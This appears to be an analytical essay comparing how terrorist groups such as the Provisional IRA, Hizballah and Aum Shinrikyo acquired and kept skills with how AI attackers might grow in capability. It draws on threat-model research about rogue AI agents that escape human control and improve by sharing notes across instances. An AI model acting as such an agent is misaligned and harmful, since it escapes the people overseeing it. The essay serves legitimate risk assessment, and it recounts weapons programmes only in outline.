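# Organizational learning in terrorist groups as a precedent for AI attackers whose capability grows

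## What it means for an attacker to learn during a campaign

Organizational learning in terrorist groups is the process by which an armed group becomes able to do things it could not do when it began. Researchers who study it take most of their ideas from work on companies. They ask where a group's new skills come from and whether those skills survive when people leave. *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a two-volume study by Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, applied these ideas to five armed groups. It defines terrorism as a tactic in which a non-state group uses premeditated violence to coerce an audience larger than the people it attacks. A "terrorist group" is any group that has chosen this tactic, whether or not it also uses others.

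A campaign is all of one attacker's preparations and attacks, from the first attempt to the end. Many terrorist groups start badly. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, took about five years, from 1990 to 1995, to get from its first failures to its worst attack. How attackers gain skill during a campaign has recently become a question about AI systems too, because they can now carry out attacks over many steps. In July 2026, for example, AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI attackers have almost no history, so people who worry about them have reason to ask how much of the long history of armed groups applies.

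### Rating an attacker once

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what abilities. Security planners use threat models to decide what to defend against, and AI companies use them to decide what to test before releasing a system. Usually the author rates the attacker's ability only once, as it is at the start of the campaign.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every phrase describing a potential attacker from the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Three of the twelve did not describe an attacker at all. OpenAI wrote of "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft wrote of low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert actors. Magic, which builds AI for programming, gave the most detailed description, a malicious person with the skills of a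 talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Even that description fixes the attacker's skill at the start, although most undergraduates would improve over three months of steady practice.

These labels affect how researchers test AI models. In an uplift study, researchers give a model to one group of volunteers, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups do a task. The volunteers stand in for the attacker, so the researchers have to choose how skilled they should be. If they choose novices and the model helps only a little over an afternoon, that result applies to an attacker who stays a novice, but not to one who keeps going for a year, learns from several failures, and reaches a level of skill that the study didn't test. Testing novices can also overstate how much a model helps over a whole campaign, because a model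 that matters a great deal in the first month might hardly matter in the twelfth, when the attacker can manage without it.

Zhang's remedy is to rate an attacker on six attributes (technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon), each on a scale of four or five steps. One worked example is a gang of five criminals with rented infrastructure, moderate funds, a good command of AI tools, little knowledge of their targets and a time horizon of a week at most. This is much better than "moderately capable", but it still describes the attacker at a single point in time. An evaluator may enter a range instead of a single step, but only to express doubt about an attacker or to cover a population of attackers. Zhang's commentary notes that a patient attacker can recover and learn from failed attempts, and that a larger organization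 can carry on through failures and pass on what it knows. Either could move an attacker along the scales, but the scales have no way to record that movement.

A snapshot of capability is enough for some attackers. Zhang cites records of American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016, of which 272 contained usable dates. Planning took less than a day in about 5% of those cases and no more than ten days in one in five, which leaves little time for practice. It took much longer in others, though in 98% of all the dated cases it finished within three years. These figures measure only the time spent planning an incident, and a group that attacks repeatedly can also improve between attacks.

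An attacker's ability can also fall. The Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia, with about 100 members, lasted two years. According to Jackson, Baker and colleagues in *Aptitude for Destruction, Volume 2*, it never learned what it needed to keep going after its leaders were captured.

### Four ways to become more capable

Attackers often become more dangerous for reasons unrelated to learning. In a hypothetical example, six people want to stop the trains in their city but at first cannot.

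Suppose a terrorist group attempts an attack three times and fails, and after each failure its members meet to work out what went wrong and change the plan. The fourth attempt succeeds, and so does the fifth, which two newcomers carry out after the others have taught them. The group has learned, because it can now do something with the same means that it could not do before.

Now suppose the group grows from six members to sixty but learns nothing. No member is more skilled than the original six were, and most attempts still fail. But the group makes ten times as many attempts, so about one a month succeeds.

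In another version, a retired signalling engineer joins the group. Within a week the group can do what it had failed to do for a year, because the engineer already had the skill. It loses this ability if the engineer quits.

Or a wealthy sympathiser pays for equipment that does the difficult part by itself, and any of the six can switch it on. In this case the gain comes from money and tools.

A rise in a group's successful attacks per month can have several explanations, and learning is only one of them. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how many members the group had at each point, how many attempts failed, and who did the decisive work. Secret groups do not publish this information, and failed attempts often leave no public trace. A claim that a group "learned" because its attacks increased is therefore suspect until someone has addressed the other explanations.

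In practice the routes also overlap, since money can buy time to practise and an engineer can teach. RAND's researchers separate them less sharply, listing recruiting experts, engaging consultants and obtaining technology among the ways a group acquires knowledge. On their account, learning can begin when an engineer joins. The distinction is still useful because only the recruit has the skill until other members can do the work, and a group may learn nothing from what it buys.

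### What counts as learning

Both volumes of RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* define organizational learning strictly, as sustained changes that involve intentional action by or within the group at some point. That action may be a search for new knowledge or methods, an evaluation of what the group already does so that members keep what works and drop the rest, or a deliberate effort to spread useful knowledge inside the group or to other groups. A change counts as learning only if it also benefits the group.

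In this definition of learning, "intentional" rules out luck. The researchers write that a group that cannot learn depends on its members happening to have the right skills already, or on its usual tactics happening to suit the targets. "Sustained" rules out a single success that nobody can repeat. "Benefits the group" includes learning to avoid arrest, or to avoid the kind of attack that turns the group's own supporters against it, so a group can learn a good deal without becoming more lethal.

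Jackson and colleagues describe an organization as a system with a "memory" greater than that of any one member. Knowledge has become fully organizational when the group no longer depends on particular people to use it. By that standard, the hypothetical train saboteurs had learned something when the newcomers were able to carry out the fifth attempt. If only one founder had known how to do it, that founder's arrest would have returned the group to its starting point.

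Other scholars define learning more broadly. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology (2016) quotes in a report on how terrorists learn, counts any change of beliefs, and any new beliefs, skills or procedures, that result from observation. A group that studies a failed attack and draws the wrong lesson has learned under Levy's definition but not under RAND's, which requires the change to be beneficial. RAND's definition is harder to apply, because analysts must know what the group wanted and outsiders often have to guess. It also makes it pointless to ask whether learning helps terrorist groups, because learning is beneficial by definition. But it is more useful for judging how dangerous an attacker may become, since a wrong lesson does not add to the threat. Wrong lessons do matter for explaining why so many groups stay bad at what they do.

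The choice of cases limits what the study can show on that last point. The five groups were Aum Shinrikyo, the Lebanese movement Hizballah, the Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah, the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA) and the radical environmentalist movement. Jackson and colleagues picked them partly for their reputation for innovation, and acknowledge that they did not examine poor learners in detail. Their work is therefore good evidence of how groups learn successfully, but it can't be used to estimate how often groups that set out to learn succeed.

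### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge can be written down or drawn, so passing it on may take no more than handing over a book. RAND's researchers also count finished devices as explicit knowledge, since a device carries its maker's knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, such as an expert's feel for when something is about to go wrong. People often have to learn it from an expert face to face or through their own practice.

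PIRA's mortars show the gap between explicit and tacit knowledge. Early in its campaign in Northern Ireland, the group found that stronger defences had made bases and police stations hard to attack with its existing weapons, so it decided to build mortars, reportedly working from military reference books. The books supplied explicit knowledge more or less at once, but the mortars performed poorly for a long time. Shells went far off course and killed civilians, and some weapons killed the members using them. The group's engineers watched what happened, changed the designs and tried again, while some cells became expert in using the weapons. The knowledge the group gained this way was largely tacit. Late in the campaign, PIRA used mortars against the Prime Minister's residence in Downing Street and against Heathrow Airport.

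RAND's researchers also distinguish discontinuous change from continuous improvement. The group made a discontinuous change when it took up mortars, an activity new to it, and improved continuously as it corrected their faults over a long period. A threat model that rates an attacker only once can miss either kind of change, but missing a discontinuous one is worse because defenders may have prepared for the wrong weapon.

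Most activities need both explicit and tacit knowledge. Experts can sometimes put part of their tacit knowledge into words that others can read, though RAND's researchers caution that this may take considerable resources. An AI model trained on vast amounts of text can give a beginner explicit knowledge in seconds, but it is much harder to say whether it can also shorten the practice a beginner needs. Zhang draws on scholarship that treats tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes and distinguishes experts from "sub-experts", who know the theory but lack practical experience of weapons work. If that is right, an attacker with an excellent written source may still be far from success.

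### When the attacker is an AI system

A person may use AI as an adviser or a tool in an attack, in which case the attacker is still human. Or the AI system may carry out the attack itself and choose the steps along the way. Such a system is an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. An agent is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, developers adjust the weights repeatedly using examples. After training the weights normally stay fixed, however much people use the model. Each running copy of a model is called an instance, and thousands of instances can run at once with identical weights. They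 differ in their context, which is the text each instance is working from, including its instructions, the steps it has taken so far and the results its tools have returned. Context works like short-term memory, in that it has a limited size and disappears when the instance stops unless the system saves it.

An AI instance that fails may do better on its next try if the failure is still in its context. But the model itself has not changed, so a fresh instance can repeat the mistake. For the lesson to last, the system must store it where other instances will read it, or developers must train the model further. RAND's distinction between what one member knows and what the organization knows applies fairly well here.

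The other ways of becoming more capable also have counterparts among AI attackers. Running a thousand instances instead of ten is like adding members. Swapping in a stronger model is like recruiting an expert, except that every instance becomes the expert at once. Extra computing power and better software correspond to money and tools. Only an improvement that comes from the agents' own attempts and outlasts the instance that made them resembles what PIRA's engineers did.

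Some threat models already allow for an attacker whose capability grows. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to use publicly available information to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, profiles such a system as an attacker. It calls a rogue AI agent "a fundamentally novel category of threat actor". It acknowledges that this language risks making machines sound like people, but uses it for its structured vocabulary and makes no claim about what machine agency is. The profile is set between the current capabilities of AI systems and those expected soon. Part of the evidence is a 2025 benchmark of self-replication, the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself. The models tested managed many of the component tasks but did not pose a credible threat of self-replicating, and the researchers who ran the test thought the full ability could arrive within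 a few generations of models. Because results for 2025 models are little guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026, a fixed rating of the attacker's capability would not have been adequate.

The growth in that forecast comes from developers releasing better models. For the train saboteurs, the equivalent would be a more skilled person taking over the work. An agent that ran for weeks could also improve itself by writing better tools, sharing discoveries among its instances, or using more computing on each decision. These measures mostly bring out abilities that the weights already contain. Further training could add new abilities, but it would cost far more and be more likely to attract notice.

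The history of armed groups can inform a judgement about an AI attacker that learns during a campaign only if it answers some fairly specific questions. One is how quickly attackers improve with experience, after allowing for groups that merely got bigger. Another is why plenty of groups with members, money and motive never became much better at violence. The reasons may be peculiar to people who must hide, who lose comrades to prison and who need years to acquire a skill. What carries over to AI agents depends heavily on whether any of those reasons would slow down a thousand instances that can read one another's notes.

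## How armed groups acquire, share and keep skills

How fast a group improves depends partly on how it acquires a new skill and what it then does with it. RAND's researchers use a model from management research that divides organizational learning into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it among members and storing it for later use. The order can vary, and one person can do several of these at once. For example, a member who sees an attack go wrong and acts differently next time has acquired and interpreted knowledge without telling anyone. But if a group neglects any of the four, its knowledge stays with particular members and is lost when they are gone.

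The model is useful mainly because it breaks a vague question into smaller ones. Outsiders can rarely establish whether a secret group "is learning", but they have a better chance of finding out who trained its members or whether its work continued after an arrest.

### Acquiring knowledge

A group can get knowledge from outside by watching other groups, working with them, consulting or recruiting experts, or obtaining documents and equipment. It can also draw on what its founders already knew, what members notice during operations, and its own deliberate research. Small groups look outside more often because they seldom have everything they need. The founders' knowledge matters most early on and less as conditions change.

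Watching another group takes little effort, but observers see the effects of an attack and hardly any of the preparation, so they usually learn too little to repeat it. Groups can learn more by cooperating if their aims and habits are compatible. Jemaah Islamiyah learned about explosives through its ties with al-Qaeda. Andrew Mumford, a political scientist who summarized a British Academy conference on terrorist learning in 2015, reports that PIRA also looked abroad, drawing comparisons after 1969 with conflicts in Vietnam, Aden, Palestine and the Congo. It also offered training to armed groups in Spain, Colombia and South Africa.

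Hizballah had the best-equipped teachers of RAND's five cases. Iran trained it in intelligence work early on, which improved its ability to learn other things. Support from Iran and Syria also saved it effort. When its opponents learned to block some of its weapons, Hizballah got better ones from its sponsors, whereas PIRA had to have its own people work on the same kind of problem. RAND's researchers describe such support as freeing up part of a group's "learning budget".

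In the late 1990s, Hizballah's sponsors supplied it with advanced anti-tank missiles and trained its fighters to use them as regular armies do. Hizballah's small units could not have survived the counterattacks that this way of fighting invited, so the group had to work out its own methods before the missiles were of much use. Despite the expert instruction, it lacked the tacit knowledge that suited its circumstances, because its instructors had never fought under them.

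### Interpreting it

Interpretation needs information about what happened, members who know enough to understand it, and time to think. Members then judge whether the group's present methods work, whether a new method would help and is feasible, and which old habits to give up. RAND's researchers place some emphasis on giving up old habits, which they call unlearning. The process ends in a decision to keep, change or drop something.

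Some of the radical environmentalists in RAND's study, who acted under names such as the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, concluded that sabotage in wilderness areas was doing less and less for their cause. They turned to suburban housing developments, where attacks attracted more public attention. This change came from reconsidering the purpose of their attacks and required no new technical skill.

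Jemaah Islamiyah improved its technical skills after early failures. On Christmas Eve 2000 it planted 38 bombs, but almost half failed to explode, and premature explosions killed some of its members. The group reviewed its operations afterward, and its bombings later became much more reliable. In October 2002 its bombs killed 202 people in Bali.

Groups most often misinterpret their experience because causes are hard to trace. A group that changes three things between attacks cannot tell which one made the difference, and an explosion destroys much of the evidence. The problem is worse when units act independently and each changes something at the same time. Some leaders refuse to discuss failures because they want to appear successful. A group that succeeds by luck may well credit its method, and Mumford thinks that scholars overlook the role of luck in terrorist learning.

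There is also less evidence about interpretation than about the other processes. RAND's researchers found little in published work about how the five groups judged success or chose what to try next. They could usually tell that a group's behaviour had changed, and sometimes that it had held a review, but they seldom learned what the participants concluded.

### Distributing it

Distribution spreads knowledge from a few members to others in the group through conversation, training or manuals. More people can then use the knowledge, and more might notice mistakes in it. Sharing tacit knowledge is especially dangerous for people in hiding because they usually have to meet to do it.

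Size and secrecy both make it harder for members of a group to learn from one another. Patrizio Peci, a leader of the Italian left-wing armed group the Red Brigades, recalled that while the group was small, its members discussed everything, including how to dress in the street, and studied the mistakes that had led to arrests. Once it had grown and split into sealed compartments, a general discussion was almost impossible, and everyone did more or less as they pleased.

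PIRA tried to gain the security of separate cells while still sharing skills between them. After security forces infiltrated it, the leadership replaced a fairly open structure with small cells that were supposed to have little contact with one another. RAND's researchers describe the change as "incomplete", because members and contacts kept moving between cells to share knowledge they could not pass on any other way. This was a failure of secrecy, but it probably helped the group keep improving.

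Groups that run training camps face the same choice on a larger scale. In *Indonesian jihadi training camps*, Chernov Hwang and Schulze describe how militants moved from permanent camps to mobile, temporary and online ones as they lost the space to train unobserved. They cite the jihadist strategist Abu Musab al-Suri, who wanted training to take place everywhere, including in small safe houses. He accepted that training in the houses would include much ideology and little military skill, since anything more would attract attention. A group that moves its training indoors may therefore keep its numbers and convictions while its members become less competent.

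### Storing it

New groups keep what they know in their members' heads. Older ones also store it in manuals, customs, shared language and the way they divide up work, and with allies or on websites outside the group. A group that stores its knowledge well can keep its abilities even when it loses members.

Hizballah changed how it kept skills by reorganizing. At first it drew teams for special tasks from the circle around its leaders. These teams carried out their operations, but the rest of the group learned little from them. Later it created permanent specialist units, where people doing the same work could build up experience and pass it to newcomers. When Israel killed Hizballah's leader in 1992, a struggle for control followed, but the group showed no apparent loss of ability. This is modest evidence that the group kept its skills well, because a political leader seldom holds the technical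 skills. The loss of an entire specialist unit would be a better test, since grouping experts also makes it easier to lose them together.

The environmentalists had almost no organization in which to store knowledge. They followed a model called leaderless resistance, in which individuals and small cells act on their own without orders. The movement kept them capable by publishing its manuals openly, so that any sympathizer could get one. This worked because the manuals described simple acts such as vandalism and arson, which require little tacit knowledge. The movement had lowered its ambitions to fit what it could teach in writing. A cell that discovered something useful also had no organization to report it to, although activists could share what they knew at large gatherings.

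Written records can be captured, and researchers know about many groups' manuals only because police seized them. Knowledge kept in members' heads is even easier to lose. Groups that use suicide attacks are the extreme case, because the person with the most direct experience dies and the group has to assign others to collect what it knows about the tactic.

### The Provisional IRA's mortars

PIRA's mortar programme involved all four processes and lasted more than twenty years. The group first used home-made mortars in 1972 because defended bases were too hard to attack with its other weapons. In principle it could have bought mortars abroad, but it then had few connections and knew little about dealing with the international arms market, which helped push it into making its own.

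PIRA's early mortars killed civilians and some of the members firing them, and the shells often failed to explode even when they reached a target. Early in the campaign, more PIRA members died from their own bombs than at the hands of the British Army. Trial and error is harsher for an armed group than for a company, because an error can kill the person who would have learned most from it. Mumford reports that Paul Gill, a conference speaker, argued that creativity was getting PIRA members killed and that worries about their safety held innovation back. Over time, the number of its own members killed per bombing operation fell greatly.

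PIRA members who used the mortars could improve their technique without consulting anyone. They usually could not tell why a weapon had malfunctioned, so reports probably had to go back to the group's engineers, who altered the design and sent out a new version. PIRA also tested weapons in remote areas, away from its opponents. Knowledge of how to make and use mortars gradually spread through the group.

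The IRA's deadliest mortar attack came thirteen years after its mortar programme began, when it killed nine officers at the police station in Newry on 28 February 1985. Toby Harnden, a journalist who wrote a history of the IRA in South Armagh, suggests that a smaller attack on a base in November 1984 had been a rehearsal. This is his inference, but if he is right, outsiders who judged the November attack only by its damage would have missed its purpose.

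In 1987 police captured Gabriel Cleary, PIRA's director of engineering, during a failed attempt to import arms. A former member, Sean O'Callaghan, described Cleary as the man most responsible for the group's home-made weapons. During the five years Cleary spent in prison, PIRA kept introducing new and more effective mortars, and in February 1991 it attacked the Prime Minister's residence in Downing Street. This is the best evidence in RAND's study that a group's knowledge had become organizational, because the programme should have stalled if the skill had been Cleary's alone.

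PIRA's attempt to build anti-aircraft missiles, by contrast, depended heavily on one American engineer, whom the authorities arrested before the work was finished, and the group lost the progress it had made. The two projects differed in more than how they stored knowledge, since missiles are harder to build than mortars and the missile project was newer. Still, PIRA had had fifteen years to spread its knowledge of mortars, longer than it had for missiles.

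PIRA's progress with mortars was never smooth. In January 1990, almost five years after Newry, it fired on the base at Newtownhamilton. Paul Rundle's *The PIRA Mark.10 Mortar*, written for a British Army museum, records that only one of the bombs landed inside the base and that it failed to explode. The Downing Street attack killed nobody. When the group fired on Heathrow Airport three times in March 1994, none of the bombs went off. PIRA's mortars were at their best in 1985 and then got worse if judged by deaths, but they kept improving until the end if judged by the targets the group could reach and the attention it gained. The right measure depends on what the group wanted from each attack, and a death toll also depends on who happens to be in the building.

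### Eight characteristics that affect learning

RAND's researchers list eight characteristics that help or hinder a group's learning. They drew the list from earlier research on many kinds of organizations and illustrated it with examples from the five cases.

| Characteristic | Effect on learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and command | Independent units experiment more; central control makes it easier to change strategy | PIRA's cells tried new kinds of attack, some of which disrupted their leaders' negotiations |
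| Stable membership | People who stay build up skill and keep it in the group | PIRA's long-serving South Armagh unit made fewer mistakes |
| Communications | Knowledge has to reach those who can use it | Hizballah had a formal process for developing its doctrine |
| Capacity to absorb knowledge | Members find new methods easier if they resemble what they already do | PIRA's first attacks with rocket-propelled grenades were largely ineffective |
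| Culture | Members experiment if leaders tolerate failure | PIRA's leaders tended to excuse experiments that went wrong |
| Operating environment | Frequent operations give practice; a safe place allows testing | PIRA, Hizballah and Aum Shinrikyo all had room to experiment |
| Resources | Learning takes people and money away from attacks | PIRA and Aum Shinrikyo both ran research programmes |
| Outside connections | Contacts supply what the group cannot develop itself | Jemaah Islamiyah learned from al-Qaeda |

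Autonomy helped PIRA's cells invent things, and its leaders could choose which inventions to repeat. But that autonomy also made it hard for the leaders to run a consistent strategy, or to stop attacks when they were trying to negotiate. Hizballah's tighter command let it change the direction of the whole group more easily, but left its units less freedom to experiment.

The researchers treat the environment as perhaps the most important of the eight. Their cases seemed to divide into groups that had found somewhere to experiment away from direct pressure and groups that had not. How often a group attacks also matters. PIRA and Hizballah carried out many operations in fairly stable theatres, so they had many chances to make small improvements. Jemaah Islamiyah and Aum Shinrikyo attacked only occasionally and had fewer.

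START, a terrorism research centre led by the University of Maryland, compared armed groups that had attempted complex engineering, among them PIRA, the Colombian rebels of FARC and the Mexican criminal organization Los Zetas. Its researchers suggest that such groups are more likely to succeed if they take risks, commit substantial resources for a long time, do their research in a specialized unit somewhere fairly secure, persevere after setbacks, and have or can easily get the expertise. Most of this matches RAND's list, but perseverance is new, and PIRA's twenty years of work on mortars support including it. Case studies may overstate its importance, though, because a group that persevered for twenty years and got nowhere would be less likely to attract one.

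RAND's researchers chose their five cases partly for their reputation for innovation, which weakens their list of eight characteristics said to help groups learn. Showing that stable membership helps, for example, would require knowing how many stable groups never improved. The researchers do mention a few poor learners, including the Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army. Terra Lliure, a Catalan group, lasted about twenty years without working out how to win much support among Catalans. Black Star in Greece kept to two simple kinds of attack and showed neither the interest nor the ability to learn others. These descriptions are too brief to show whether the groups lacked the eight characteristics, and the researchers did not try to measure how much each one matters.

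Comparisons within a group answer part of the objection. PIRA's South Armagh unit shared a cause, an enemy and a leadership with the group's other units, but its members had worked together for longer, and it had fewer arrests than any other PIRA brigade area. That comparison is fairer than one between PIRA and Black Star, though the unit also had geographical advantages from being on the border with the Irish Republic. RAND picked Aum Shinrikyo as a success, but the group's attempt to make biological weapons largely failed, even though it had money, a secure place to work and its own research programme. Several of the eight characteristics were evidently not enough for a group that lacked knowledge it needed and would not seek out the people who had it.

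### Knowledge without practice

The political scientist Michael Kenney studied failures as well as successes. He wrote *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. For the report, he spent five months in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed many militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts.

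Kenney uses two Greek terms, *techne* and *métis*, for what terrorists need to know. *Techne* resembles explicit knowledge and is the same whether a militant gets it from a camp in Pakistan or a document online. *Métis* resembles tacit knowledge, but Kenney adds that it is local, so experience of guerrilla war in Afghanistan or Bosnia does not teach anyone how to prepare an attack unnoticed in a Western city. On this account, the hard part for most militants is turning instructions into competence in the place where they mean to act. They have to practise to do this, which exposes them to the police.

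Kenney concludes that knowledge without practice tends to end in failed plots, and that formal education is a poor substitute for practice. The main example is a pair of plots in Britain. The medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were highly educated and could follow written instructions as well as anyone, but they lacked practical skill. Two years earlier, four men whom Kenney describes as petty criminals had bombed London's transport system, and 56 people died, including the bombers.

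The contrast is somewhat oversimplified. Mohammed Siddique Khan, who led the 2005 London bombers, had worked as a teaching assistant, and he and one of the others had trained in Pakistan. Their success may owe as much to instruction from experienced people as to their own practice. It also owed something to their having grown up in the country they attacked, where they could move around without attracting notice. The Madrid bombers of 2004 had lived in Spain for years, and several had trafficked drugs, which gave them practical knowledge and useful contacts. Two or three plots are too few to establish a failure rate, but they do support the narrower claim that a person who has read widely but has no practical experience may be further from a successful attack than a less educated person with relevant experience.

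### Recruiting people who already have the skill

The Madrid case also shows that a group may get its experience from people who gained it elsewhere. A statistical study of militant leaders supports this too, though less strongly than it first appears to. Austin Doctor, Sam Hunter and Gina Ligon, of a terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, published the study in 2023 and summarized it for CREST, a British security research centre. They collected data on the backgrounds of leaders active between 1989 and 2013 and compared the terrorism their groups committed in wartime. Groups whose leaders had any military experience carried out about two more terrorist attacks a year on average than other groups, and killed about 19 more non-combatants.

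The researchers then separated combat experience from formal military training. If a leader had been in combat, their model predicted more than twice as many attacks in a year and more than three times as many deaths. It predicted fewer deaths if a leader had received formal military training.

Doctor, Hunter and Ligon argue that combat teaches leaders to see violence as a solution and that formal training restrains them, so leaders differ in how willing they are to attack civilians. The combat result could also reflect imported skill, since a veteran brings tacit knowledge that other members would need years to build up. Skill alone does not easily explain the result for formal training, because a trained officer should also be good at organizing attacks. Training could still raise both skill and restraint, and these figures would not reveal it. Long and brutal wars may also produce both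 veteran leaders and attacks on civilians without one causing the other. The study is therefore good evidence that a leader's past matters, but only weak evidence that skill is the reason.

In their case studies, RAND's researchers found that PIRA, Hizballah, Jemaah Islamiyah and Aum Shinrikyo all used outside experts, and that access to people with military experience was particularly important for several of the groups. But experience gained elsewhere has to fit the task, as al-Qaeda found while preparing the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two of the men it first chose as pilots, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. In California they struggled to rent an apartment, let alone learn English and complete pilot training. Al-Qaeda replaced them as pilots with recruits who had lived in Germany for years, spoke English and already knew how to get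 by in a Western country.

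## Aum Shinrikyo, 1990 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo rarely sought out people with the right experience. When its leader wanted a new weapon, he gave the job to a trusted believer whose background seemed close enough. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult worked on both biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks caused no known injuries, while its chemical attacks killed more than twenty people. Both programmes had the same leader and funding and faced the same police, so comparing them is fairer than comparing programmes from two different groups.

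Most of what outsiders know about decisions inside the cult comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former members in Tokyo between 2008 and 2012, including some on death row. Of the 25 interviews they list, 20 were with two men: Tomomasa Nakagawa, who had been the leader's doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya, the cult's best chemist. Prison rules limited each meeting to an hour and forbade recording. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, would not talk to them. The account of the failed biological programme therefore comes mostly from people who did not run it, and a main source on the chemical programme had reason to stress his own skill.

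### A yoga school with money

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and later took the name Shoko Asahara. He preached that a catastrophe was coming. At first he taught that his followers could prevent it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The cult had about 1,300 members in mid-1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its Japanese membership at about 10,000 by 1995, with branches abroad and a large following in Russia.

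Members who took vows gave the cult everything they owned and lived in its communes. Their number grew from 3 at the end of 1986 to 390 three years later. US Senate investigators estimated the cult's total resources in 1995 at more than a billion dollars. Other estimates start at 300 million, which is still exceptionally large for a terrorist group.

The cult killed people before it had any unusual weapons. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a training exercise, and the leaders secretly burned the body because they were about to apply for legal recognition as a religion. A few months later they strangled the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave. In November 1989 Asahara sent six men to kill Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, and they killed his wife and baby son as well. Relatives found a cult badge in the home. The police came to question Asahara sixteen days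 after the murders, but he had already gone to Germany.

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament in a campaign that cost about seven million dollars. He received 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million, and afterwards decided that the public was not worth saving. Some members who had left the communes to campaign did not come back, and one of Sakamoto's killers ran off with 1.5 million dollars.

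### The first biological attacks

While planning Sakamoto's murder, Asahara had asked his aides what the most powerful poison was. Hideo Murai, a physics graduate who had worked for a steel company, suggested botulinum toxin, which a bacterium produces. After the election Asahara ordered four of his aides to get it. Endo, a former graduate student in virology, took charge, and the physicist Kenichi Hirose managed production under him. The cult wanted to do everything itself, partly for secrecy and partly because its leaders thought this would be quicker and cheaper.

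In the spring of 1990 members tried to poison people near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing. The group already had reason to doubt that its poison worked, because a member had fallen into a production tank and nearly drowned without becoming sick. Nakagawa also tested it on animals. It seemed to have no effect, but a few died anyway, so he could not be certain.

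The leaders disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some blamed the material, others the equipment or the weather, and they had no good way to find out who was right. Even with scientific advice and twenty years of hindsight, Danzig and his colleagues list five possible causes and think that several may have applied at once. Bleek thinks the group most likely never had the right organism, in which case better work on the later steps would not have helped.

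The failed attacks did Asahara little harm. Before them, he had told followers to come to a seminar on the island of Ishigaki if they wanted to survive a coming disaster. About 1,000 came, and many took vows there. The disaster never happened, but the cult gained committed members, and its leaders had no urgent reason to ask why the weapon had not worked.

Police then stopped both programmes by accident. The cult had bought land for a new commune through a front company, and in autumn 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud over the purchase, unaware that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities there. According to one senior member, the leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, so they dismantled their chemical and biological facilities.

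### The second biological attempt

The cult restarted its biological work in 1992. Bleek finds no outside event that explains the timing and attributes it to Asahara's whims. This time the group chose anthrax, which is caused by a different bacterium. It kept the same man in charge and still preferred to do everything itself, and it had not established why the first attempt failed.

In 1993 members tried to spread anthrax from one of the cult's buildings in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police came and took samples. The members stopped abruptly and took their equipment apart. Nobody tested the samples until after the attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The material turned out to be harmless to people, but the police would have learned from a prompt test what the cult was trying to do.

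The group changed its method and tried again elsewhere in Tokyo, but failed again. It also returned to botulinum toxin, which it used against individuals and in a subway station, again without hurting anyone. Members tried to correct their mistakes by redesigning production equipment after contamination and changing how they prepared the material. But they could correct only the faults they noticed, and they probably could not detect the most serious one.

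Fumihiro Joyu, a senior aide to Asahara, told Danzig that Asahara eventually came to believe American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts that US officials intended this. Asahara's belief was unfounded, but it still helped the cult because it favoured the chemical programme, which was starting to work.

### Chemical weapons

Aum had begun work on chemical weapons by 1990, but the work had no specialist until Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, joined. In 1991 his parents confined him at home to keep him away from the cult, but he escaped to one of its centres, took vows that September and spent a year in religious training. By November 1993 he had made sarin, a nerve agent, in a laboratory. The leaders then began building a factory to make it in bulk.

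The first two sarin attacks, in November and December 1993, were attempts to kill Daisaku Ikeda, the leader of a much larger Buddhist movement. Both failed, and the group redesigned its equipment. In May 1994 members poisoned Taro Takimoto, a lawyer who helped people leave the cult, but he survived. On 27 June they released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges whom the cult regarded as enemies. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, gives the toll as eight dead and about 140 injured. The cult went from its first sarin attack to a mass killing in seven months.

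The sarin factory went much worse. About 100 members helped build and run it, but the leaders rushed, the work was shoddy, and a serious accident occurred in July 1994. Joyu tried and failed to recruit a Russian chemical engineer with relevant experience. The plant stopped operating that December. In the 2011 first edition of their study, Danzig and his colleagues thought the plant had produced a small amount of sarin. After more interviews, they concluded that it had never reached production and that all the cult's sarin came from laboratories. Nakagawa believed the factory would have succeeded within a few more years, but this can't be verified.

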